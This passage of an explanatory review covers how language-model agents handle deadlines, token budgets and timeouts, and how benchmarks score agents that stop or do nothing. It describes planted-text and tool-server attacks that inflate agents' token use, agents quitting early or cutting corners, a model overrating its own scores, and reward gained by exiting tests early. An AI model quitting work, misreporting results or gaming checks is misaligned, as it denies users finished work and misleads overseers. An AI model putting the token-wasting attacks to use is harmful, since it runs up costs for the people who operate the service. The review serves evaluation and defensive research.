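of everything it is willing to concede. With β = 0.2, it has conceded only 3% at the halfway point but 59% with a tenth of the time left. An opponent who knows this can simply wait, as Zappa's operator waited for Rybka to give up a pawn before the fifty-move limit.

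The nearest experiment, *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models in price negotiations against a simulated opponent with a hidden level of urgency. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the available gain they captured. The benchmark varies the opponent's urgency, not the model's, and limits the number of rounds rather than the time, so it does not test whether stalling works against a partner without a clock. A direct test would show the countdown to only one side, train that side to maximise its own payoff, and record its gains and the number of failed deals.

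### Games with a known last round

Researchers have tested round limits much more thoroughly than time limits, mostly with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but the other player may retaliate in the next.

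In the last round, retaliation is impossible, so a player who cares only about points should defect. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives the standard proof, for a similar game, that such players should then defect in every round. If both players will defect in round 10 whatever happens, cooperating in round 9 earns them nothing later, so they should defect in round 9 too, and so on back to round 1. People don't defect in every round, but they cooperate less as the end approaches.

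In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told 25 models how many rounds they would play. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, compared with 10 to 20% for people. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated.

Gemini's pattern of cooperating nine times and then defecting is the best reply to tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It earns 32 points, while cooperating throughout earns 30. An opponent who expects Claude to cooperate in the last round can gain the same two extra points by defecting. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but the experiment does not rule out that Claude fails to reason backwards from the end.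 The frontier models also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

An agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) likewise became slightly more selfish in round 9 and fully selfish in the last round. Smaller models time this shift less precisely. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model cooperated less when told that the game had a fixed end, but its cooperation did not drop further in the last round.

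Cooperating in the last round is a mistake only if the player knows it is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that overlooked this. Its models cooperated in about nine out of ten moves through all 15 rounds, but nobody had told them when the game would end.

An agent that knows the deadline may still fail to predict how it will change the other side's behaviour. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It often held back for many turns and then escalated sharply near the end. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was far ahead on turn 11 of 12, mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness and lost. In another, Gemini 3 Flash predicted a conventional attack on what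 proved to be the final turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one.

There were only 21 games, and the games with a deadline also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. The simulation's accident rule also made some of GPT-5.2's attacks more severe than the model had chosen.

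## Coding agents that run out of time, tokens or context

Unlike the negotiators, who had a single deadline a few minutes away, a coding agent can work for hours under several limits at once, and it may not be able to see how close it is to any of them. The harness may then cut it off mid-task, or the agent may stop early because it misjudges how much time or space is left.

### What the harness limits and what the model can see

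A language model can use only the text in its context window, which holds the instructions, the conversation, tool results and the model's own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the size as 1 million tokens for most current Claude models and 200,000 for the rest. If the window fills while the model is writing, the response stops. Many harnesses prevent this by compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary.

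Developers add limits on time, steps and spending. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, shows how to pause an unattended Claude session once it has spent a set amount, since it might otherwise retry a failing test until morning. Harnesses can count the same limit differently. Docker's agent software, for instance, counts only the time agents spend working, so a run with a two-hour limit can take longer than two hours.

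| Limit | What happens when it runs out | What the model can see | What the agent should do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The response stops, unless the harness has compacted the conversation | A token count, on a few models | Save its progress and next steps in files |
| Task budget | Nothing, because the limit is advisory | A running countdown | Finish the most important work and report what is left |
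| Time | The harness stops the run | Only the timestamps or clock that the harness provides | Keep a working version ready to hand in |
| Steps | The harness stops the run | Only the count that the harness provides | Submit before the last step |

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a recent feature that shows a Claude model how many tokens remain for everything it does in response to one user message. The model uses this number to pace itself, but may go over the budget if stopping would be more disruptive than finishing. A separate hard limit cuts off any single response that grows too long. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, does not support task budgets.

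The countdown subtracts each piece of text only once. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens writes 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of tool results over three requests, which leaves 81,000. But the harness resends the whole conversation with every request, and the three requests together contain about 20,800 tokens of input. In a long run the resent text can far exceed the new text, so the operator can be billed for many more tokens than the countdown subtracts.

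Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends that the agent prepare for a full context window by recording which tests pass, keeping notes on its progress and saving versions of the code as it goes. A fresh agent can then continue from the files.

### Stopping early near the context limit

In 2025 Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model summarised its work, made quicker decisions, and sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of how many tokens remained were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition called the behaviour "context anxiety".

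The mistake is surprising because Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two Claude models that automatically receive a count of their remaining context. Anthropic's system gives it the total at the start and an update after each tool call, such as 165,000 of 200,000 tokens left. The model may have relied on its own estimates between updates, but that is speculation.

Cognition worked around this by switching on a trial version with a window of 1 million tokens and using no more than 200,000 of them. After 150,000 tokens, the model would have 850,000 left instead of the 50,000 in the ordinary window, so it stopped hurrying and behaved normally again. However, the model gets no warning of the 200,000-token limit, so the harness has to save or summarise the work before the model reaches it.

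Compaction lets an agent keep working after its context window fills up, so it has no need to rush as it would if the work ended there. An agent that hurries anyway makes the same mistake as the simulated Hopper that lunges at its time limit when the run is going to continue. Anthropic's October 2025 prompting guide advised developers to tell Sonnet 4.5 that the harness would compact its context, and to instruct it to save its progress and keep working.

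Anthropic later described a harness for building whole applications in which Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up too soon despite compaction. The developers had to clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with a written handover, which used extra tokens and time. Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", and they dropped the resets.

Traces of it remain in newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to hand over or trims its own work. This happens most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic therefore advises developers to hide the count where possible, and otherwise to tell the model that it has plenty of room.

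That advice is consistent with the negotiation experiments, where a countdown produced many more deals, because those negotiations really did end at zero. A session with compaction continues past the limit, so a countdown gives the model a reason to stop without any benefit.

Later guides treat early stopping as a broader problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes turns that end with the model promising to take the next step or asking for permission the user has already given. It suggests instructions that include telling the model not to treat a long session as a reason to stop. Anthropic's guides for Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 also have advice on early stopping and finishing long tasks.

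This guidance shows that early stopping still happens, but not how often. Cognition's view has changed considerably. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article, a Cognition employee says the biggest improvement is how long Fable 5 can work alone.

### Predicting how long a task will take

To meet a deadline, an agent also needs some idea of how long its work will take. In 2026, researchers tested this in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks. They removed the usual time limits, asked each agent to predict its runtime, and timed the work with an outside clock. On runs that scored at least 95%, Claude Fable 5 overestimated its runtime by a factor of 3.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 9.9. Predictions were least accurate for short tasks.

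When the researchers asked how long a skilled human would need, both models gave estimates three to four times as long as the ones they gave for themselves. The models evidently allow somewhat for their own speed, but far too little.

An agent's average time estimate can be accurate even when its predictions for individual tasks are poor. In an earlier test on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Neither model could tell long tasks from short ones very well. When one task took twice as long as another, the predictions typically differed by less than 20%. Opus 4.8's average was closer because it happened to work for about as long as it usually guessed.

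On the same benchmark, Sol tended to stop after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of the task's difficulty. Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%, compared with 82.0% for Sol. The two models ran in different harnesses, so stopping early may explain only part of that gap. Sol may stop because it wrongly judges the work to be finished, since it gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs whose actual scores were below 50%. The harness also matters, since GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex.

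The agents were much better at judging how much time had already passed. They almost always reported it correctly when they had a tool that returned the elapsed time. Without the tool, they were only a few percent off, because file dates and test reports contain many clues. The estimates were clearly worse when the researchers gave the models only a transcript, and the errors doubled when the researchers also removed every mention of time. Adding a clock is an easy way to nearly eliminate errors about elapsed time, but the agent still won't know how much longer the work will take.

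Even when agents can see the time, they can also fail to act sensibly on it. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote conversations in which an agent has looked something up and the user asks about it again after a short or long gap. Human judges decided whether the agent should check again or answer from the earlier result. Without timestamps, the models' choices matched the judges' about as well as random guessing (50%). With timestamps, no model reached 65%. A coding agent would make the same kind of mistake if it relied on an old test result after a colleague had changed the code.

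### Estimating the budget that remains

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can tell, partway through a task, how much more of their budget they will need. They recorded an agent working without a limit. They then replayed the recording up to each turn, told the same model how much it had used so far, and asked it to estimate a range for how much more it would need. The model could also answer that it could no longer succeed.

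The five models tested included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. Each of the first three tasks had a limit, and a run counted as a failure if it exceeded 2,500 tokens on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 3,500 tokens on questions that required several searches, or 160 turns on software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench. In the fourth task, a simulated warehouse, the agent had to manage money, weeks and storage space together.

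For a successful run with a true remaining cost R, a range from a to b scores

1 − (b − a) / R

if it contains R, and zero if it doesn't. The score can't fall below zero. If the agent needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range of 500 to 900 scores nothing because it misses, and a range of 500 to 1,600 scores nothing because it is too wide to be useful.

The models' ranges usually did not contain the actual resource use. The best result in any of the four environments was Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the warehouse, where 50.2% of its ranges contained the true figure. Models that did a task better also did not reliably estimate its resource use better. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its ranges contained the true figure less often (23.1% against 36.5%).

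Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and budget estimation. They describe the measure of estimation inconsistently, as the accuracy of the ranges in one place and the prediction of success or failure in another. Calculating the correlation from their published results for the three tasks with a success rate gives about 0.45 for either measure. It disappears when Qwen3-235B, the weakest model on all three tasks, is excluded. The link is therefore weak at best among the stronger models, although this rests on only 12 combinations of model and task.

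The models also recognised failure late. On runs that would fail, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had gone, and this dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, simply stopping a run the first time the model called success impossible would have saved a lot of tokens:

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms during successful runs |
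|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The false-alarm column gives the share of individual checks, not of whole runs. Overall, the rule would have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The rule can save this much even with models that detect failure late, because it stops a run the first time the model labels success impossible. If each check on a failing run had a one-in-four chance of producing that label, five checks would stop the run about three times in four. The rule saved almost nothing on the search questions, where runs were short. Asking the model at every turn also uses tokens, which the replay method deliberately keeps separate from the tokens used on the task.

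Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting success or failure on Sokoban from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after training, though, the ranges it predicted for resource use contained the resources it actually used only 47% of the time. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept just 17 to 36% of their score, so an agent would probably need training on the kind of work it will do.

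In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining budget more often than they overestimated it. Claude Code and Codex instead overestimated their runtimes, most likely because of the difference in units. A prediction in minutes depends on how fast a model writes as well as how much it will write, and the runtime experiments suggest that models underestimate their own speed.

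An agent can underestimate its tokens and still overestimate its time if it assumes it writes more slowly than it does. For example, an agent that expects to write 40,000 tokens at 20 tokens a second would estimate 33 minutes. If it actually writes 60,000 tokens at 80 a second, it finishes in 12.5 minutes, so it has underestimated its tokens by a third and overestimated its time by a factor of 2.7. Underestimating tokens may lead an agent to start work it can't finish, and overestimating time may lead it to skip work it had time for. Nobody has measured both errors on the same runs, so this explanation remains untested.

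### When outsiders use up the budget

An agent's budget can also run out because someone else has wasted it. Coding agents read web pages, other people's code and skill files (instructions for a particular kind of task), any of which an outsider may be able to edit. Kumar, Roh and colleagues planted unrelated, time-consuming problems in this kind of material (*OverThink*, 2025). The models worked on the planted problem at length, then usually still did what the user had asked. The user sees a normal answer and often can't see the reasoning, while whoever runs the service pays for the extra work.

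On one set of factual questions, the planted text raised OpenAI's o1 from 160 reasoning tokens per answer to 7,440, a 46-fold increase, and every answer was still correct. On a set of murder mysteries that needed more reasoning to begin with, the increase was sixfold, from 1,300 to 7,710. The text added between 6,000 and 7,500 tokens in both cases, so the multiplier depends heavily on how much reasoning the original question needed.

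A later version of the paper tested three coding agents on small programming tasks, with the problem planted in a skill file, a project's README or the code itself. All the agents' programs still passed their tests.

| Agent and model | Increase in reasoning tokens | Increase in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.9 to 4.3 times | 2.8 to 3.7 times |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1 to 2.8 times | 2.1 to 4.2 times |
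| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 10.1 to 12.7 times | 2.1 to 7.7 times |

Kumar and colleagues consider Claude Code the most robust of the three. This is true of its reasoning, but its total output at least doubled, partly because the agents wrote extra files to solve the planted problem. These tasks normally took fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens, so a single planted problem would probably add a much smaller proportion to a run that lasts for hours.

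Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. GPT-5 and the older o3-mini used the same number of reasoning tokens per question without the attack, but under attack GPT-5 used about 3,600 and o3-mini about 2,200. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 under attack, and Claude 3.7 used 1,710. The experiments counted tokens rather than seconds, but longer responses normally take longer to generate. If the attack makes an agent reach its token limit, the user may also pay for an incomplete or empty answer.

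A limit on the length of each response does not stop an attack that spreads wasted tokens over many responses. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes altered tool servers that led agents to make long series of calls but still let them complete the task correctly. The cost of a query rose up to 658-fold, and the agents generated more than 60,000 tokens. The tests used an emulator and mostly simple tasks with one tool, so the figures may differ for agents in real use.

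*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways an attacker can waste an agent's budget. The attacker can return repeated error messages so that the agent keeps retrying, or insert useless text that stays in the context. Because the harness resends the conversation with each request, 10,000 tokens of this text would add 300,000 input tokens over the next 30 requests. An advisory countdown that counts each piece of text only once would fall by only 10,000 tokens.

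Kumar and colleagues found that existing defences against planted text mostly failed or made the model worse at its task. Chen and colleagues enforce the budget outside the agent, where planted text can't change it. Their software divides a task into subtasks and gives each a token allowance, based partly on how many tokens the same work normally takes. Before each request to the model, it reserves the most tokens the request could use. If an agent has 8,000 tokens left, the software blocks a request that contains 5,000 and allows a reply of up to 4,000. No request can use more than the amount reserved for it, so the total stays within the allowance.

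The agent can't get a new allowance by retrying or changing its plan. If a subtask stops early, the agent may continue with tokens from a shared reserve that is never refilled. Simpler limits can give the agent a new allowance. Docker's counters, for example, return to zero when the server restarts, even if the agent resumes the same conversation.

Chen and colleagues report that their design capped token use and preserved performance on ordinary tasks. It requires subtasks that the software can define in advance and check automatically, for example by confirming that an order has gone through. Much open-ended programming is hard to divide this way. A hard limit stops an attacker from running up the bill, but the attacker may still use up the allowed tokens and leave the user with unfinished work.

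## How benchmarks score agents that stop, time out or do nothing

A coding agent that runs out of time or tokens may leave behind half-edited files or a working repair that it never submitted. Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare agents, need a rule for scoring this work. Most use a checker, a program that inspects the final files, database or written answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the checker receives the result whether the agent finished or the harness cut it off.

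Many checkers ignore how the run ended, so an agent can pass without doing anything if the correct final state is the same as the starting state.

### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench ("tau-bench") tests customer-service agents. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. Company rules forbid some of the requests. At the end, the checker compares the database with the expected one and, for some tasks, also looks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies.

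Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a serious flaw in this rule. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and the task requires no particular text. An agent that returns immediately without reading the request also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

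An agent that outputs all the data does slightly better, because the checker accepts the required text anywhere in a reply.

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

By comparison, an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

The do-nothing agent keeps the same scores under pass^k, a stricter measure meant to reward reliability, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. A real agent with a 60% chance of passing any task on each attempt would score 60% with one attempt, but only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, with five. The do-nothing agent would still get 38%.

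The overall score also mixes two abilities. If an agent passes a share a of the airline tasks where nothing should change and a share b of the others, then

score = 0.38a + 0.62b.

The do-nothing agent has a = 1 and b = 0, and it scores 38%. An agent with a = 0.5 and b = 0.31 can serve some customers but gets the same score, because it fails half the tasks in which it should leave the database alone.

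WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, has a similar flaw. Some of its questions have no answer, and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply as correct. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the tasks.

The measurement is equally wrong whether or not the do-nothing agent is trying to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. The same scoring gap would do more harm in training, where an agent under the airline rule could collect 38% of the available reward by quitting immediately, much as OpenAI's coding agent earned credit by leaving a test run early. Other benchmarks have other gaps. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent built at Berkeley got high scores on all eight without solving any tasks.

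### Real agents that scored lower

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 50 airline tasks from the original τ-bench. Nine scored below 38%.

The do-nothing agent passes 38% of the 50 tasks, or 19. An agent that passed only 5 of the 50 must therefore have failed at least 14 of those 19. The last column of the table gives this minimum for selected results.

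| Agent | Tasks passed | Score | No-change tasks failed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 | 56% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 27 | 54% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 | 44% | – |
| Does nothing (Zhu and colleagues) | 19 | 38% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 16 | 32% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 30% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 22% | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 16% | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 10% | 14 |

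This assumes that both teams scored the same tasks in the same way. An agent that failed a no-change task most likely made a change that the rules forbid, though the harness could also have recorded a crash as a failure.

The comparison is rough, partly because Kapoor and colleagues used general-purpose agent software, capped at 200 steps. Software designed for the task did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on one other benchmark and 11 of 12 on another, so the same models might have scored higher on τ-bench with a specialised agent. Most results also come from a single run. With only 50 tasks, a score near 38% has a random error of about 7 points, so DeepSeek R1's 10% is clearly worse than doing nothing, but Claude Opus 4.1's 32% is not. All the models date from 2025.

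Faults in the tasks also lowered the scores of real agents. Kirgis and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, examined logs of airline runs and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made pass^5 understate the abilities of leading agents by nearly 50%. Ambiguous instructions can't mislead an agent that does nothing, because it never acts on them.

### How the successor scores a refusal

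Kapoor and colleagues note that a newer version, τ²-bench, addresses several of the known problems with the tasks and the scoring. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports that τ²-bench checks both the final database and a set of required actions against an answer key. When the correct outcome is a refusal, a do-nothing agent should fail if the key includes looking up the booking, but it could still pass if the key requires no action. Im did not test a do-nothing agent, so the study doesn't show how often such an agent would still pass.

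Im studied the opposite mistake, in which an agent makes a change when it should refuse. The experiment covered 2,160 conversations with agents based on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Without added safeguards, the agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of the airline conversations and 0.8% of the retail ones. For GPT-4.1 alone, the airline figure was 18%, or about 9 in every 50. That is close to its result on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where it failed at least 11 no-change tasks. The benchmark versions and agent software differ, but the similarity is evidence that forbidden changes caused many of those failures.

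Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic scores. They found 11 forbidden changes and 55 conversations in which the agent did everything correctly. Im compared these labels with the benchmark's own scoring and with several language-model judges, which read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. Companies often use such judges because real customers' requests have no answer key.

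| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench's own scoring | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, given the company rules | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check for an unexpected or missing change | 0 | 2 |

In one of these cases, the agent broke the rules by cancelling a reservation. The conversation ended politely and the judge passed it, but the benchmark's own scoring failed it because the database was wrong. When given the rules, the strongest judge caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the correct conversations.

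The simple check in the last row uses no language model. It looks only at whether a task calls for a change and whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it doesn't test whether an expected change was the right one. Like τ-bench, it would also pass a do-nothing agent on every task that the agent should refuse.

The study covered only 11 forbidden changes and two older agent models, so the exact rates may not carry over to current agents. The paper's author and one colleague labelled the conversations. Still, the results suggest that a good test of a refusal needs the conversation record as well as the database, because the database can show that the agent changed nothing but not that it checked the booking and told the customer no.

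### What unfinished work is worth

Whether unfinished work can earn credit depends first on what the checker inspects. Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks, runs a hidden test script on the machine's final state, according to wal.sh's notes on the benchmark, *Terminal-Bench*. SWE-bench tests a patch, a file listing the agent's changes to the code. AssistantBench, which sets web research tasks, requires a written answer.

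| Benchmark | Work finished but not declared at the cutoff | No work at all |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Can pass if the harness still runs the tests | Fails, unless the starting state already passes |
| SWE-bench | Can pass if the harness turns the edits into a patch | Fails, because the bug is still there |
| τ-bench | Can pass if the harness still checks the database | Passes 38% of airline tasks |
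| AssistantBench | Earns nothing without a written answer | Earns nothing |

The rule for cut-off runs can noticeably change a score. In roughly 5% of the SWE-Master training runs, the agent had made a working repair but not submitted it. On a benchmark with the same pattern, the same agent would score about 5 points higher under a harness that submits such work automatically than under one that counts it as a failure.

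A timeout on τ-bench can even help an agent's score. In refusal tasks, the agent should turn down the customer's request and leave the database unchanged. If the harness checks the database after a cutoff, an agent that gets stuck on such a task before changing anything passes, although it never answered the customer.

An agent that stops on purpose can lose credit because of conflicting instructions. On AssistantBench, agents are supposed to leave the answer blank if they can't find the information. But in tests by Kapoor and colleagues, the instructions in the agent software were to mark the run as unsuccessful. Models sometimes also explained why they had no answer, and the checker counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

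Other runs end for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. Companies that serve models limit how many requests a customer can send. If the agent software hits this limit and neither retries nor reports the error, the benchmark records a wrong answer. Kirgis and colleagues add that some models refuse a task outright or stop engaging without explanation, and that benchmarks count both as ordinary failures.

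The tests that check an agent's work can time out too. Zhu and colleagues point out that the tests in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, have fixed time limits, so results may vary if the system running the tests is slow.

### Scores that depend on the machine

In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six settings, from a strict limit on computing resources to no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The gap between the top models on a leaderboard is often smaller.

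At the strictest setting, even a brief spike in resource use could exceed the limit, and 5.8% of runs hit infrastructure errors. Raising the limit reduced these errors. Readers could not tell from the leaderboard score alone whether a program failed because it was wrong or because the machine ran out of memory.

Time limits can have a similar effect when many runs end close to the deadline. Suppose the limit is 60 minutes and an agent needs between 60 and 66 minutes for a tenth of the tasks. A 10% faster machine would bring all of those tasks under the limit and could add up to 10 percentage points to the agent's score, with no change in the agent. Kirgis and colleagues list this as a threat to fair evaluation because timeouts can turn small efficiency gains into large differences in accuracy.

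Chance also affects scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. A lead of 2 or 3 points from single runs is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better, even if both ran on identical machines.

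Terminal-Bench has since adjusted its limits for version 4.0. It describes running the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then choosing limits on time, processors and memory that did not affect the final results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are model refusals and responses that exceed the output token limit.

Generous time limits make a score a better measure of whether an agent can do the work, but a worse measure of whether it can meet a deadline. An agent that never checks the time loses no points if the limit is far away, just as the negotiating agents nearly always reached a deal when they had plenty of time. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that a tight token limit distorts a test of general ability but belongs in a test of how an agent performs on a particular budget. A benchmark could measure both by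 running each task under a generous limit and a tight one.

Faulty tasks can move scores even further. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing the defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. A ranking can therefore be fairly reliable even when the scores are not. Hardware differences are a bigger risk to rankings, because each developer may test its own model on different machines.

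### Baselines, timeouts and logs

The easiest fix is to run a trivial agent before testing real ones. Zhu and colleagues include this step in a checklist for benchmark designers. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, reported such a result, and its trivial agent was a search engine. An agent that does nothing needs no language model, and its score shows how many tasks an agent can pass without doing any work. Agents that output everything, or that wait until the harness stops them, would test for other gaps.

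Tasks that raise the do-nothing baseline can still be worth keeping. Customer-service agents need to refuse some requests, so a test without refusals would reward agents that agree to everything. Designers would do better to report refusals separately and require evidence that the agent checked the facts. They could also pair each refusal with a nearly identical request that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so that a do-nothing agent would score zero on every pair.

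Benchmarks should also report timeouts separately from wrong answers. Suppose two agents both pass 60% of tasks, but one gives wrong answers on the rest and the other runs out of time. A longer limit might help only the agent that timed out. Benchmarks should give the share of runs that finished, the accuracy of those runs, and the number of cut-off runs whose work passed the tests anyway. Infrastructure errors should have their own category. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the software detect interruptions in outside services and stop the evaluation, so that users know about them.

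Some problems show up only in the run logs, which record what the agent read, wrote and did. Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 testing a specialised τ-bench agent when they found in the logs that its example file contained tasks from the test itself, so they discarded the results. On three other benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The logs also showed that some agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which a pass-or-fail score would not distinguish from a harmless failure.

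Reading thousands of logs by hand is impractical, so the team used a language model to search them and then checked samples of what it flagged. People agreed with 94% of the flags they checked for τ-bench, 87% for AssistantBench and 100% for CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. These figures measure false alarms but not how many problems the search missed.

In a search for rare events, missed cases matter more than false alarms. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such cases will be few, so a person can easily check every one that the search flags, and the search should be broad enough to miss as few as possible. The same approach would suit unusual endings, such as runs in which the agent passed without taking any action.
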